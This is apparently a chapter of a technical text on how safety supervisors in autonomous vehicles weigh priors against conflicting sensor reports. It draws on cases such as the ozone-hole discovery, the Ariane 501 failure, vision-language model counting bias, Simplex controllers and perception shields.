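A prior that is much too small does less harm than a prior of zero if the reports are independent. The table uses the detector from the running example, where each report multiplies the odds by 950.

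| Prior probability of a pedestrian | Independent reports needed to make a pedestrian more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If the supervisor's prior is 10,000 times too low, it needs only two extra reports to make up for it. But if all the sensors are cameras, a picture of a person on a lorry fools them all at once in 1 of 10,000 situations, so their agreement can multiply the odds that a pedestrian is there by at most 10,000. A supervisor with a prior of 1 in a billion could then never give a pedestrian a probability above 1 in 100,000, however many cameras agree, so in practice its prior would have the same effect as a prior of zero.

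Few designers would deliberately set a prior of zero for pedestrians, but they can do it by accident, for example by writing a hard rule or by estimating the prior from counts. If 3,500 recorded situations contain no pedestrians, the observed frequency is 0. Starting both totals of a Beta distribution at 1 gives an estimate of 1 in 3,502 instead. That is nearly 30 times too high, but later evidence can correct it.

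Rounding can also produce a zero probability. Suppose the supervisor stores the probability of an empty road as an ordinary 64-bit number and treats every camera frame as independent. Each frame without a report divides the odds of a pedestrian by about 20. After nine such frames, which take less than a second, the probability of an empty road rounds to exactly 1, and no later report can change it. Storing the logarithm of the odds prevents this.

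If the supervisor also assigns probability 0 to false reports, any report of a pedestrian has probability 0, and Bayes' rule requires dividing 0 by 0. The result is undefined, so what the program does next depends on how the programmer handled errors.

### When two measurements are far apart

Many reports contain a measurement instead of a yes or no. A prior can then hide an anomaly even though it gives every possible value some probability.

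Suppose a driver has left a broken-down car and is waiting by the barrier at the outer edge of a hard shoulder 3.5 metres wide. The supervisor's prior is that the driver will stay at the barrier, give or take a metre. Then a camera, also accurate to about a metre, places the driver 6 metres from the barrier, in the nearest lane.

The prior and the camera's error are usually each modelled as a *normal distribution*, or bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The best estimate is then an average weighted by precision. Since the prior and the camera are equally precise, the estimate is halfway between 0 and 6, or 3 metres. Its standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.7 metres, which gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.4 metres.

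The supervisor's prior put the driver at the barrier and the camera put them in the lane, but the calculation puts them near the edge of the hard shoulder, with a 76% probability that they are still on it. Neither source supports that position. The width of the interval also doesn't depend on the camera's reading, so if the camera had reported 60 metres, the supervisor would have estimated that the driver was 30 metres away, with an interval of the same width.

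The result changes if one of the distributions has *heavy tails*, meaning it gives more probability to values far from its centre. A normal curve falls to about one 66-millionth of its peak height at six standard deviations from its centre. The *Cauchy distribution*, whose height is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + x²), looks similar near the centre but has fallen only to 1/37 of its peak at x = 6. The table gives the result for each combination, with the same expected position and reading.

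| Prior | Camera error | Most probable distance from the barrier | Probability that the driver is in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.0 m | 24% |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 0.3 m | 0.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | 5.7 m | 98% |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | 0.2 m or 5.8 m | 47% |

The second row assumes that a 6-metre camera error is unusual but believable and that a driver 6 metres from the barrier is almost impossible, so the calculation rejects the reading. The third row reverses these assumptions and rejects the prior. When both tails are equally heavy, the curve has one peak near the barrier and another in the lane. The average is still 3 metres, but that position is only about a third as likely as either peak. A supervisor that passed on only the average would lose the useful finding that one of the two sources is badly wrong.

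O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of work on this effect. In heavy-tailed models, one source typically dominates, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict becomes more extreme. In the second row's model, the supervisor's estimate changes less as the reading becomes more surprising. A reading of 3 metres moves the estimate to 0.7 metres, a reading of 6 moves it to 0.3, and a reading of 20 moves it to 0.1.

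This is sensible if large discrepancies usually come from the camera. But the designer decided which source would prevail in a large conflict by choosing the shapes of the curves, and may have chosen them only because the formulas were convenient. It would be better to base the shapes on how often each kind of surprise occurs. Suppose drivers leave the barrier in 1 of 100 situations and the camera makes a gross error in 1 of 1,000. If both kinds of surprise are spread over the same range of positions, a reading far from the barrier is ten times as likely to come from a driver who has moved as from a camera error, so the prior should have the heavier tail.

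The theory is less useful for a whole car. O'Hagan and Pericchi report proofs for models ranging from one observation of one quantity to many quantities at once, but say these results fall far short of covering the complex models in routine use. A designer therefore has to test how a real system responds to a large conflict.

### Gates and range limits

Since one extreme reading can ruin an estimate based on normal curves, tracking software often uses a *gate*, which discards any reading that differs too much from the predicted value, for example by more than three standard deviations. In the barrier example, the driver's position and the camera's error each have a standard deviation of 1 metre, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 metres. The gate discards any reading more than 4.2 metres from the barrier, including the reading of 6 metres.

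Discarding one reading does little harm, but discarding readings becomes a problem if the driver really is in the lane and the camera keeps detecting the driver there. The table assumes that the driver stands still and that the camera's errors are independent.

| Method | Estimate after one reading of 6 m | Estimate after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curves, no gate | 3.0 m | 5.5 m |
| Heavy-tailed camera error, no gate | 0.3 m | 5.7 m |
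| Normal curves with a gate | 0 m | 0 m |

The heavy-tailed model nearly ignores one surprising reading but revises its estimate when ten agree. The gate discards all ten because it compares each one with a prediction that doesn't take the earlier ones into account. The supervisor therefore behaves as if it had a prior of zero for readings outside the gate.

The supervisor has two simple remedies. It can let its uncertainty about the driver's position grow until it accepts a reading. Once the standard deviation reaches 1.7 metres, the gate is wide enough to admit a 6-metre discrepancy. It can also keep the rejected readings and compare them with one another. Random errors usually scatter, so ten rejected readings at the same place suggest either a real object or a persistent fault, and both need attention.

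A *range limit* is a cruder filter that rejects any value outside fixed bounds, whatever the system currently predicts. Its effect depends greatly on whether the software deletes rejected values or marks and keeps them.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story about a range limit concerns the ozone hole, a severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the decline in May 1985, using ground measurements from Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried two ozone instruments in orbit since 1978, so people wondered why NASA hadn't reported it first. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the popular explanation that researchers had told their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, so the low values went undetected.

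Two of the NASA scientists involved, Bhartia and McPeters, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The satellite measured ultraviolet light, and a program calculated the amount of ozone from those measurements. That calculation is unstable unless it starts from typical profiles of how ozone varies with height. The program had 21 of these profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (one unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick). It couldn't reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged them. According to a reconstruction on the climate science site RealClimate, the program flagged values below 180 units.

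The measurement therefore required the prior, which also matched what the scientists expected. Bhartia and McPeters recall a consensus that total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade worldwide, and that the first signs would appear about 40 kilometres up.

Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team didn't get to the October 1983 readings until June 1984 (August, according to RealClimate). A large share of the Antarctic data came out flagged. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and first suspected the satellite, which was well past its planned lifetime of one year. The team soon ruled out a satellite fault, and RealClimate notes that the values for the rest of the world looked normal.

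The team then compared the satellite's readings with those from an instrument on the ground. The only public Antarctic data came from the South Pole station, which the team had good reason to trust. The station had reported normal ozone levels, about twice the satellite's figures. Its readings were incorrect because the operators had used the wrong channels on the instrument, as the station's own scientists reported in 1986.

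In Reiter's theory of diagnosis, the two minimal explanations were that the satellite was wrong, or that both the expectation and the ground station were. The usual preference for a single fault favored the first explanation, but the second was true. The team wasn't careless in looking for a second source, but checks can fail too, and this one happened to fail in the same month as the anomaly.

The station's data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December 1984, five months before Farman's paper appeared, the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference. It showed its first map of the hole at that conference in August 1985. In a published letter, McPeters calls it a "myth" that the code threw out the data, and mainly blames the wrong values from the South Pole.

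In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, had written to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm the low ozone values at Halley Bay. The letter went to someone who measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it reached the satellite team, which wouldn't process that month's data until the following summer anyway.

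Farman gave a harsher account in a British Library interview, quoted in a reader's comment on the RealClimate page. He said NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it", because nobody had written a message to show how much data the program had disregarded. He thought it mad to spend millions on an instrument and not pay one person to look at the results. But he too said that NASA hadn't deleted the values and could go back to them.

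Both sides agree that the program flagged the low readings and kept them, but they disagree about how closely anyone was watching. The conference summary is strong evidence that the team knew about the low values before Farman published, and Farman himself dates NASA's knowledge to about January 1985. Bhartia and McPeters saw the daily handling of flagged data firsthand, which Farman did not, though they were also defending their own work. Even if they noticed the low values within hours of processing, the readings were already eight months old.

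Because the team had kept the readings, it could still recover totals from them. As a temporary fix, the team extended the profiles for 200 and 250 units downwards so that the program could calculate lower totals. The extended profiles had the wrong shapes, but later maps showed that the errors in the totals were not large. These rough estimates outside the expected range were far more useful than flags alone.

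A supervisor can therefore record every report it rejects and count the rejections in each place. The detector in the running example should give about one false report per 1,000 situations. If the supervisor rejects 20 reports in 1,000 situations on one stretch of motorway, something has changed. Perhaps a new sign is causing false reports or road workers are on foot there, but no single rejected report would reveal either explanation.

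### Ariane 501

Software can also treat an unexpected value as proof that the equipment is broken. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out the sequence:

- A unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement calculated a figure related to its horizontal velocity.
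- The software tried to convert this figure to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. The figure was larger, which caused an error.
- The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier.
- The failed unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

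The velocity was normal for an Ariane 5. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight. The calculation that failed wasn't useful after lift-off, and the designers had kept it running mainly to match Ariane 4's software.

The engineers identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they judged them to be either physically limited or well within a safe margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this judgment against trajectory data. As with the Schiaparelli simulations, the design treated an outcome that nobody expected as impossible. Here the zero probability was implicit in the number format, which could not represent values outside its range.

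The Board blamed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. If a component breaks at random, shutting it down and switching to a backup is rational. But a valid value that the designers failed to foresee will have the same effect on every unit with the same software, and the system switched off two healthy units. The Board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. Schiaparelli's software made the opposite error by accepting an impossible altitude.

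The supervisor would make the equivalent mistake if it disabled a detector for repeatedly reporting pedestrians on a motorway. A detector that reports something it has never reported there before may be broken, but the supervisor should first determine what the reports would imply if the detector were working. A second detector with the same software can't settle whether the first is broken.

### When the perceiver expects the usual answer

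In these cases, the surprising value reached the software that rejected it. A learned perceiver can lose the value before it reaches such software, because the perceiver also acquires a prior from training.

Experiments with *vision-language models*, which take an image and a question and reply in words, show how strong these expectations can be. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models on pairs of images. One image in each pair showed something ordinary, such as a rabbit with two ears, and the other was the same picture with a different number of one feature, such as four ears. An image generator made the pictures, and people checked that the features were clearly visible. The 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, from animals to vehicles and logos, and mostly use small numbers to keep the counting easy.

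The majority answer of 25 people, each choosing from four options, was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered images, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual number. If the models had just been bad at counting, their errors should have been spread more evenly.

High accuracy on ordinary images did not guarantee high accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered images right. Among the models in the main comparison, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered images, at 64.6%. In most of the open model families, larger models did better on altered images, but none came close to its own score on ordinary images.

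An earlier study, *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), found an even larger drop. Five models were shown pictures such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a puma with a fifth leg. They answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered versions and gave the expected wrong answer 75.7% of the time. The tests differ, so the higher score of 49.5% in *CounterCount* doesn't show that models improved. The earlier test included optical illusions, crowded game boards and small logos on cars, and people under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96% on it.

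#### Evidence that the model has but doesn't use

The models often seem to have the right information internally. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing stage, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy, while the models themselves got about 2% of the leg questions right. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two models gave more weight to the relevant part of the image when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly, 35% more in one model and 20% more in the other.

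Recognising the subject appears to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name wasn't the cause. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy by 21 points, to 38%, by removing the background. Alzahrani and colleagues tried four changes, and each gave a modest gain.

| Change | Models tested | Average gain on altered images, in percentage points |
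|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the features to be counted | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warning the model that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Letting the model reason before it answers | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increasing the weight on the features to be counted | 14 | 3.3 |

Blurring and reweighting would be hard to use in a car because both relied on people having marked where the altered feature was. A car that already knew where to look for the anomaly would have less need of them. The gain from reweighting is also an upper bound, since the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model. The warning needs no such marking and had little effect on ordinary images, but it still left the average at 53.8%.

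Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Vo and colleagues found that as models reasoned at greater length, their accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell. Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped very little.

#### Models that follow the picture

Other tests show the opposite tendency. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) changed the colours and relative sizes of familiar objects, for example by making a strawberry blue. They asked three fairly small models (seven billion parameters each), "What color is this strawberry?" The models were right about the changed colours more than 80% of the time, nearly as often as with normal colours.

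They then asked what colour *most* strawberries are, while still showing the blue one. The models had answered such questions correctly 84–87% of the time with ordinary pictures, but their accuracy fell to 38–47% with the altered ones, because they often gave the colour shown instead of the usual one.

So a perceiver's bias towards the usual answer depends on the task and perhaps on the model. Some of the difference may arise because a colour covers the whole object, while a fifth leg is a detail that a model can miss after recognising a dog. All three studies used edited or artificial images, and none tested whether a detector notices a person on a motorway. A designer therefore has to measure their own perceiver's bias on the kind of anomaly that concerns them.

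Golovanevsky and colleagues' result also matters when a designer uses one vision-language model both to describe the road and to supply the general knowledge for checking that description. If the model is given the same image when it answers the general question, a false detection could also change its answer about what is normal, and the check would be worthless. The designer should ask the general question without the image.

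#### A conflict that never appears

Suppose a supervisor holds the usual numbers as its rules, such as "rabbits have two ears", and receives the models' answers from *CounterCount*. For the altered images, the models gave the correct, unusual number 49.5% of the time and some other wrong number 11.4% of the time. Both contradict the rule, so the supervisor would notice a conflict. In the remaining 39.1% of cases, the models gave the usual number, which matches the rule. The supervisor would record that perception and prior knowledge agree, even though the models' answer came from the same prior knowledge and not from the image.

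On the motorway, a perceiver with this bias would report a person as a bollard or a shadow, or not at all. An engineer who looked only at conflicts would find that the supervisor's rule performed very well, because the perceiver had misreported or omitted many of the exceptions.

To find such cases, the supervisor needs evidence that depends less on what is usual. A radar could detect something moving across the road without labelling it. The supervisor could also rerun the detector with the motorway cropped out of the image, leaving only the object, and treat a change of label as a conflict. The second run would show how much the surroundings influenced the first answer, though it wouldn't be independent confirmation.

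### What a weaker prior costs

Strong priors exist because most surprising reports are false, so weakening every prior is not necessarily safer. When a satellite that has outlived its design life suddenly returns strange values, a fault is usually the right first guess. A heavy-tailed prior for the driver at the barrier makes the supervisor follow the camera as readily when a reflection causes the reading as when the reading is correct. A perceiver that expects dogs to have four legs will usually be right about a dog half hidden behind a car.

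The running example shows how much harm this can do. The table covers ten million situations, 100 of them with a pedestrian, and assumes that the supervisor concludes a pedestrian is present whenever that is more likely than not. The two sensors are independent and have the same error rates.

| Prior and evidence | Real pedestrians accepted, out of 100 | False pedestrians accepted |
|---|---|---|
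| Prior of 0, any number of sensors | 0 | 0 |
| Correct prior (1 in 100,000), one sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Correct prior, two sensors | 90 | 10 |
| Prior of 1 in 100, one sensor | 95 | 10,000 |

Using the inflated prior results in five more pedestrians detected than using the correct prior with two sensors, but also in 1,000 times as many false detections. If each situation lasts three seconds, the car would register a nonexistent pedestrian about once every 50 minutes.

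With one sensor, a supervisor using the correct prior accepts no more pedestrians than one using a prior of zero. A single report is too weak here, so rejecting a true one doesn't prove that the prior is wrong. If the second sensor agrees, the combined evidence can outweigh the correct prior, but it can never outweigh a prior of zero. Raising the prior from zero to a small, realistic value makes the supervisor accept almost no additional false reports, while raising it far above the true frequency makes it accept many.

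The supervisor can still use the higher figure where it is correct, such as beside a vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder with its door open, and keep the lower one for the rest of the motorway.

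## Acting before the conflict is settled

After one report, the probability of a pedestrian on the motorway is about 0.9%, so the supervisor should conclude that the road is clear. It should probably still slow the car down, because the right action, unlike the right conclusion, depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### A small probability can be enough

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, and that slowing down always prevents the collision. Let a needless slowdown cost 1, and let p be the probability of a pedestrian. Driving on then has an expected cost of 1,000p, and slowing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Slowing is better when

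1,000p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/1,001

or about 0.1%. Before any report, p is 0.001%, and the car should keep its speed. After one report, driving on costs 9.4 on average and slowing costs 0.99, so the car should slow.

The drawback is a lot of needless braking. In ten million situations, the car would slow for 95 real pedestrians and 10,000 false reports, or about 105 needless slowdowns for each real pedestrian reported. Slowing is still the better choice here, because failing to slow for a real pedestrian is treated as 1,000 times as bad as slowing needlessly, and 105 is much less than 1,000.

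The answer depends on how bad each outcome is, which nobody can measure exactly. If a collision were only 100 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the threshold would be about 1% and the car should drive on after a single report. If slowing prevented only half of the collisions, the threshold would double from 0.1% to 0.2%. Suppose instead that the pedestrian is so close that only an emergency stop would help, and that a needless emergency stop in fast traffic is 50 times as bad as a needless slowdown. The threshold is then 50/1,050, or 4.8%, and one report isn't enough to justify stopping.

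To act this way, the part of the system that chooses actions needs the probability as well as the belief. The supervisor believes "the road is clear" both before and after the report, but the car should drive more slowly after it. Ranks are precise enough to make this decision roughly. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as slowing needlessly, the threshold is rank 3, so the car should slow when a pedestrian's presence has rank 2 (after one report) but not when it has rank 5 (before any report). A supervisor that uses default rules can have a separate rule for the action, such as "a report on a motorway normally means slow down", which applies even when the supervisor concludes that nobody is there.

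### The value of a second look

The supervisor could also check a second sensor before it decides. The table below shows the average costs after the first report if the second sensor is independent and has the same error rates. The last row assumes that a slowdown the car ends early costs 0.1.

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Drive on | 9.4 |
| Slow at once | 0.99 |
| Wait for the second sensor and slow only if it agrees | 0.47, plus the cost of waiting |
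| Start slowing, and speed up again if the second sensor finds nobody | 0.57 |

Almost all of the 0.47 comes from the 5% of pedestrians whom the second sensor misses. If waiting added no risk, checking the second sensor first would reduce the expected loss from 0.99 to 0.47, a saving of about half a needless slowdown. At 30 metres per second, however, waiting does add risk. If the delay made the collision unavoidable for more than about 6% of the pedestrians whom the second sensor confirms, slowing at once would be better. Starting to slow while the second sensor checks avoids most of this risk and increases the expected loss from needless slowing only slightly, so it is usually the sensible policy.

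Checking a second sensor is useful only if some result would change the action. If the second sensor finds nobody, the odds of a pedestrian fall to about 1 to 2,100. When a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, those odds are below the threshold for slowing down, so the car can carry on. If a collision were 3,000 times as bad, the car should slow down whatever the second sensor found, and checking it first would only waste time.

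The second look must also be subject to different causes of error than the first. Running the same detector again on the same image therefore adds no evidence, and a second camera can still misread the picture on the lorry. According to *GURU* (2026), the established defence in nuclear plants against software faults shared by identical copies is to use different designs.

#### Robots that look again

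*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that stacks household objects and whose plans can include steps to gather information. A neural network assigns a probability to each relation between objects, such as "the cup is on the box". The planner typically treats a relation as true if its probability is above 0.7 and false if it is below 0.3. If the probability falls between these thresholds and the relation matters to the plan, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then tries again.

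In 50 trials, the robot succeeded 88% of the time with these actions and 78% without them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2 to 18 percentage points, so the benefit could be small. The paper gives different figures elsewhere (a 15% drop without the actions in one place, a gain of 4.7–10% in another). Each look reduced the remaining uncertainty by about 29%, so an uncertainty of 0.5 would fall to about 0.36 after one look and 0.25 after two. Looking too readily lowered success. With the certainty threshold at 0.9, the robot succeeded 78% of the time, the same as at 0.5, and the best setting was 0.6.

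Under Wu and Yu's rule, the robot should look only when the current uncertainty times the expected gain in information exceeds the cost of the action. This rule accounts for the stakes only if the designer includes them in the gain, and their fixed thresholds don't account for them at all. That is fine for a robot stacking cups, but a car using those thresholds would treat a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9% as "certainly false" and would neither slow down nor look again.

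### Planning for several possibilities at once

A system can also choose a plan that works whether or not the report is true. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) does this for robots that get their facts from a vision-language model. The robot asks the model yes-or-no questions about an image and turns the answers into a probability for each fact. It multiplies these to get a probability for each complete state of the scene, and removes states that violate the task's constraints, such as those with one object in two places. It then collects the most probable states until their total probability reaches a chosen level, much as Delgrande's method does for beliefs. Finally, it looks for one plan that reaches the goal from all of the collected states.

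In one example, a kitchen robot has to put milk away. The model gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and 95% that the bottom one is, though the bottom shelf is harder to reach. If the robot acted only on its best guess, it might use the top shelf and knock over a jar. It uses the bottom shelf when it plans for the top one being either clear or occupied.

In the experiments, the system searched for the largest set of states that a single plan could handle. It succeeded 32.6% of the time in a world of stacked blocks, compared with 16.7% for planning from the best guess, and 80.0% compared with 70.7% in a grocery task. A planner given the true state reached 100% and 95% on the same tasks, so perception errors still caused many failures. With two small vision models whose probabilities were very vague, the method brought no improvement on the grocery task.

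Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors about different facts are independent. Azran and Keren tested what happens when this assumption fails by making groups of errors occur together. The sets still contained the true state in 84–98% of cases, while the best guess was right in as few as 3.8%, but the sets grew to up to 4.6 times the necessary size. The test was artificial, so it doesn't show how strongly a real model's errors are linked.

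On the motorway, a pedestrian could drop out of the set in two ways. If the designer enters "no pedestrians on motorways" as a hard constraint, every state with a pedestrian gets a probability of zero. Even without that constraint, the empty road has a probability of 99.06% after one report, so a set at the 99% level would contain only the empty road, and the plan would ignore the pedestrian. The designer should therefore derive the level from the probability above which the car should slow. If that probability is 0.1%, the set must cover at least 99.9%.

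Such a plan also treats every state in the set alike, whether its probability is 0.2% or 50%. It is therefore useful for finding easy precautions, like the lower shelf, but not for deciding whether to take ones that require much more time or effort.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers often let a complicated controller drive only while a simpler one is ready to take over, an arrangement called the *Simplex* architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. It might only be able to keep a car in its lane and stop it.

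The complicated controller can operate only in states from which the safe controller can recover. Engineers certify this region of states, and the monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system leaves it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region for a mobile robot by keeping several safe controllers and choosing among them according to the context.

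All of this depends on the monitored state being correct. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), control passes to the safe controller when the monitored state indicates that continuing would violate a safety condition. If a pedestrian is missing from that state, nothing triggers the switch.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to perception itself. Alongside the neural detectors, an older algorithm finds obstacles from the geometry of LiDAR measurements (distances measured with laser light). It is much less capable than a neural network, but engineers can work out exactly which obstacles it will detect. A simplified example in the paper assumes that it always detects an obstacle at least ax + b high, where x is the distance to the obstacle and a and b depend on the sensor. This gives the greatest distance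 at which the car is sure to detect an object 10 centimetres high, and so the highest speed at which it can always stop in time. When the algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural detectors missed and a collision is possible, the safety layer intervenes.

A system can avoid collisions without identifying obstacles or telling them apart. Bansal and colleagues show that staying clear of every obstacle is mathematically the same as staying out of the total space they occupy. Their short survey of fatal crashes includes one in which the software ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying them, as happened in Tempe.

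This avoids much of the motorway conflict. The supervisor's rule is only about pedestrians, so it doesn't rule out a solid object in the lane. If the LiDAR finds one, the car should brake before settling whether it is a person. Classification still matters for objects beside the lane, because a person, unlike a bollard, may step into it. Bansal and colleagues agree that classification is valuable for predicting movement. Their guarantee also relies on assumptions about perception, since it covers only obstacles and conditions that fit their model of the LiDAR, but engineers can write down and check those assumptions.

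### Shields when perception is wrong

Shields let the controller choose actions and block only individual ones, but most assume that the system's true state is known. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption. Its perception component outputs a set of possible states, sized to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

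They tested this on a simulated robot standing in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. When they required a higher probability that each set included the true state, the sets grew and the aircraft left the taxiway less often. But large sets often contained states that called for opposite actions, such as steering left and steering right, and then the shield blocked every action, which the researchers call being *stuck*. They suggest that a stuck system could take another reading, halt or alert a human operator, but they didn't study what happens next.

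The 99% figure holds only if the images the system receives in operation resemble those the designers used to size the sets. They may differ even in perfect weather, because the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the system receives.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) measure how often the perceiver gives each output in each true state. Because the data are limited, they keep a range for each frequency, and the shield tracks every state probability that these ranges allow. In their worked example, the probability of state 1 starts between 40% and 60%. The perceiver then gives an output that has a 70–90% probability in state 1 and a 20–40% probability in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is then between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the designer requires 60% confidence,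 the shield blocks it because the probability could be as low as 54%, even though the midpoints of the ranges would give 73%.

The table shows the taxiway results, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. Each run lasted up to 20 steps. The two comparisons used different perception data, so figures can be compared only within each one.

| Comparison | Shield | Left the safe area | Stuck | Completed |
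|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One estimate of each frequency | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| First | Range for each frequency | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Second | Set of possible states (2025 method) | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Second | Range for each frequency | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The 2025 method is the safest in the second comparison mainly because it stops nearly every run. Even the better shields let the aircraft leave the safe area in a quarter or more of the runs. The formal guarantee also weakens over time. If each action must be safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The guarantee applies only if the perceiver's true error rates lie within the measured ranges. Fog that raised the rate of missed pedestrians beyond its range would void the guarantee without warning from the shield.

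Ignoring probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Scarbro and Mangal also tested an earlier shield that treats every possible state alike, whether its probability is 49% or 0.01%, and on the taxiway it blocked almost every run from the start. On a motorway, where a pedestrian is always possible, such a shield would never allow motorway speed.

A shield whose state estimate is wrong can let a dangerous action through or block the only good one. If the estimate wrongly includes a vehicle in the next lane, the shield will forbid the lane change that would have avoided hitting a person.

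### Self-doubt in the Constitutional Controller

The doubt discussed so far has been about the road, and *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) adds doubt about the machine itself. Its controller flies a small drone under written rules, called a constitution, that forbid flying over red blocks and require the drone to keep a distance from yellow ones and go slowly over green ones. A probabilistic logic program calculates how likely the drone is to obey all the rules at each position and speed.

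The drone doesn't always fly where its controller sends it. A neural network learned from test flights how large the position error tends to be at each speed, heading and controller setting. Kohaut and colleagues call this *self-doubt*. The system averages the probability of obeying the rules over all the places the drone might end up, then picks a route that balances this probability against travel time.

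With self-doubt, the drone completed all 45 flights at fixed speeds without a crash. A baseline with the same rules but no self-doubt crashed in 11 of 45, all among the 15 flights at the highest speed. The baseline always took the short route between the yellow blocks, which was safe only when the drone flew slowly. When the controller could also choose the speed, it slowed down near the green blocks and sped up again afterwards.

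This measure of uncertainty covers the drone's movement but not its perception. The researchers gave the positions of the blocks a fixed uncertainty, and the drone had no way to represent uncertainty about whether a block was there. A car could use the same design for its detector by learning how the rate of false and missed reports changes with rain, darkness and speed. The controller also calculates the probability that the drone is obeying its rules at each moment, and Kohaut and colleagues suggest that this probability could trigger emergency routines. On the motorway, a fall in that probability would be a reason to slow down before any particular report arrived.

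### When to ask a person

A remote operator can't make the first decision on a motorway, because the car would travel 300 metres in the ten seconds the operator might need to understand the scene. The car has to slow down by itself. The operator can help with what comes next, for example when the car is crawling behind an object for which its sensors give conflicting readings. Asking the operator makes sense if the car can wait safely and the operator can find out something that the supervisor can't. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that designers measure how often a system gets stuck before they deploy it. The designers would then also know how often it would need to ask for help.

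The operator needs to see the evidence and not only the supervisor's verdict. A message that reads "pedestrian on motorway, probably false" invites agreement and gives the operator nothing to check. A useful display would show:

- the video from before and after the report, with the object marked
- which sensors detected it, which looked and found nothing, and which couldn't see that spot
- the rule or map entry that the report contradicts
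- what the car is doing now, what it will do if nobody answers, and how long that leaves

The arrangement would fail if operators received too many requests. Suppose one operator looks after 50 cars and receives every report of a pedestrian. If each situation lasts three seconds, a false alarm arrives about once a minute and a real one about every hour and three-quarters. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, and after a few shifts would have good reason to do so. People also find it hard to stay alert for rare events, and the operator in Tempe was distracted even with only one car to watch.

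The threshold for alerting the operator should therefore be much higher than the threshold for slowing down. If the system alerts the operator only when two independent sensors agree, the same 50 cars produce an alarm about every hour and 40 minutes, and nine out of ten alarms are real. The operator would not be alerted to about 5 of every 95 pedestrians the first sensor reports, but the car can still slow down for them.

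### When stopping is dangerous

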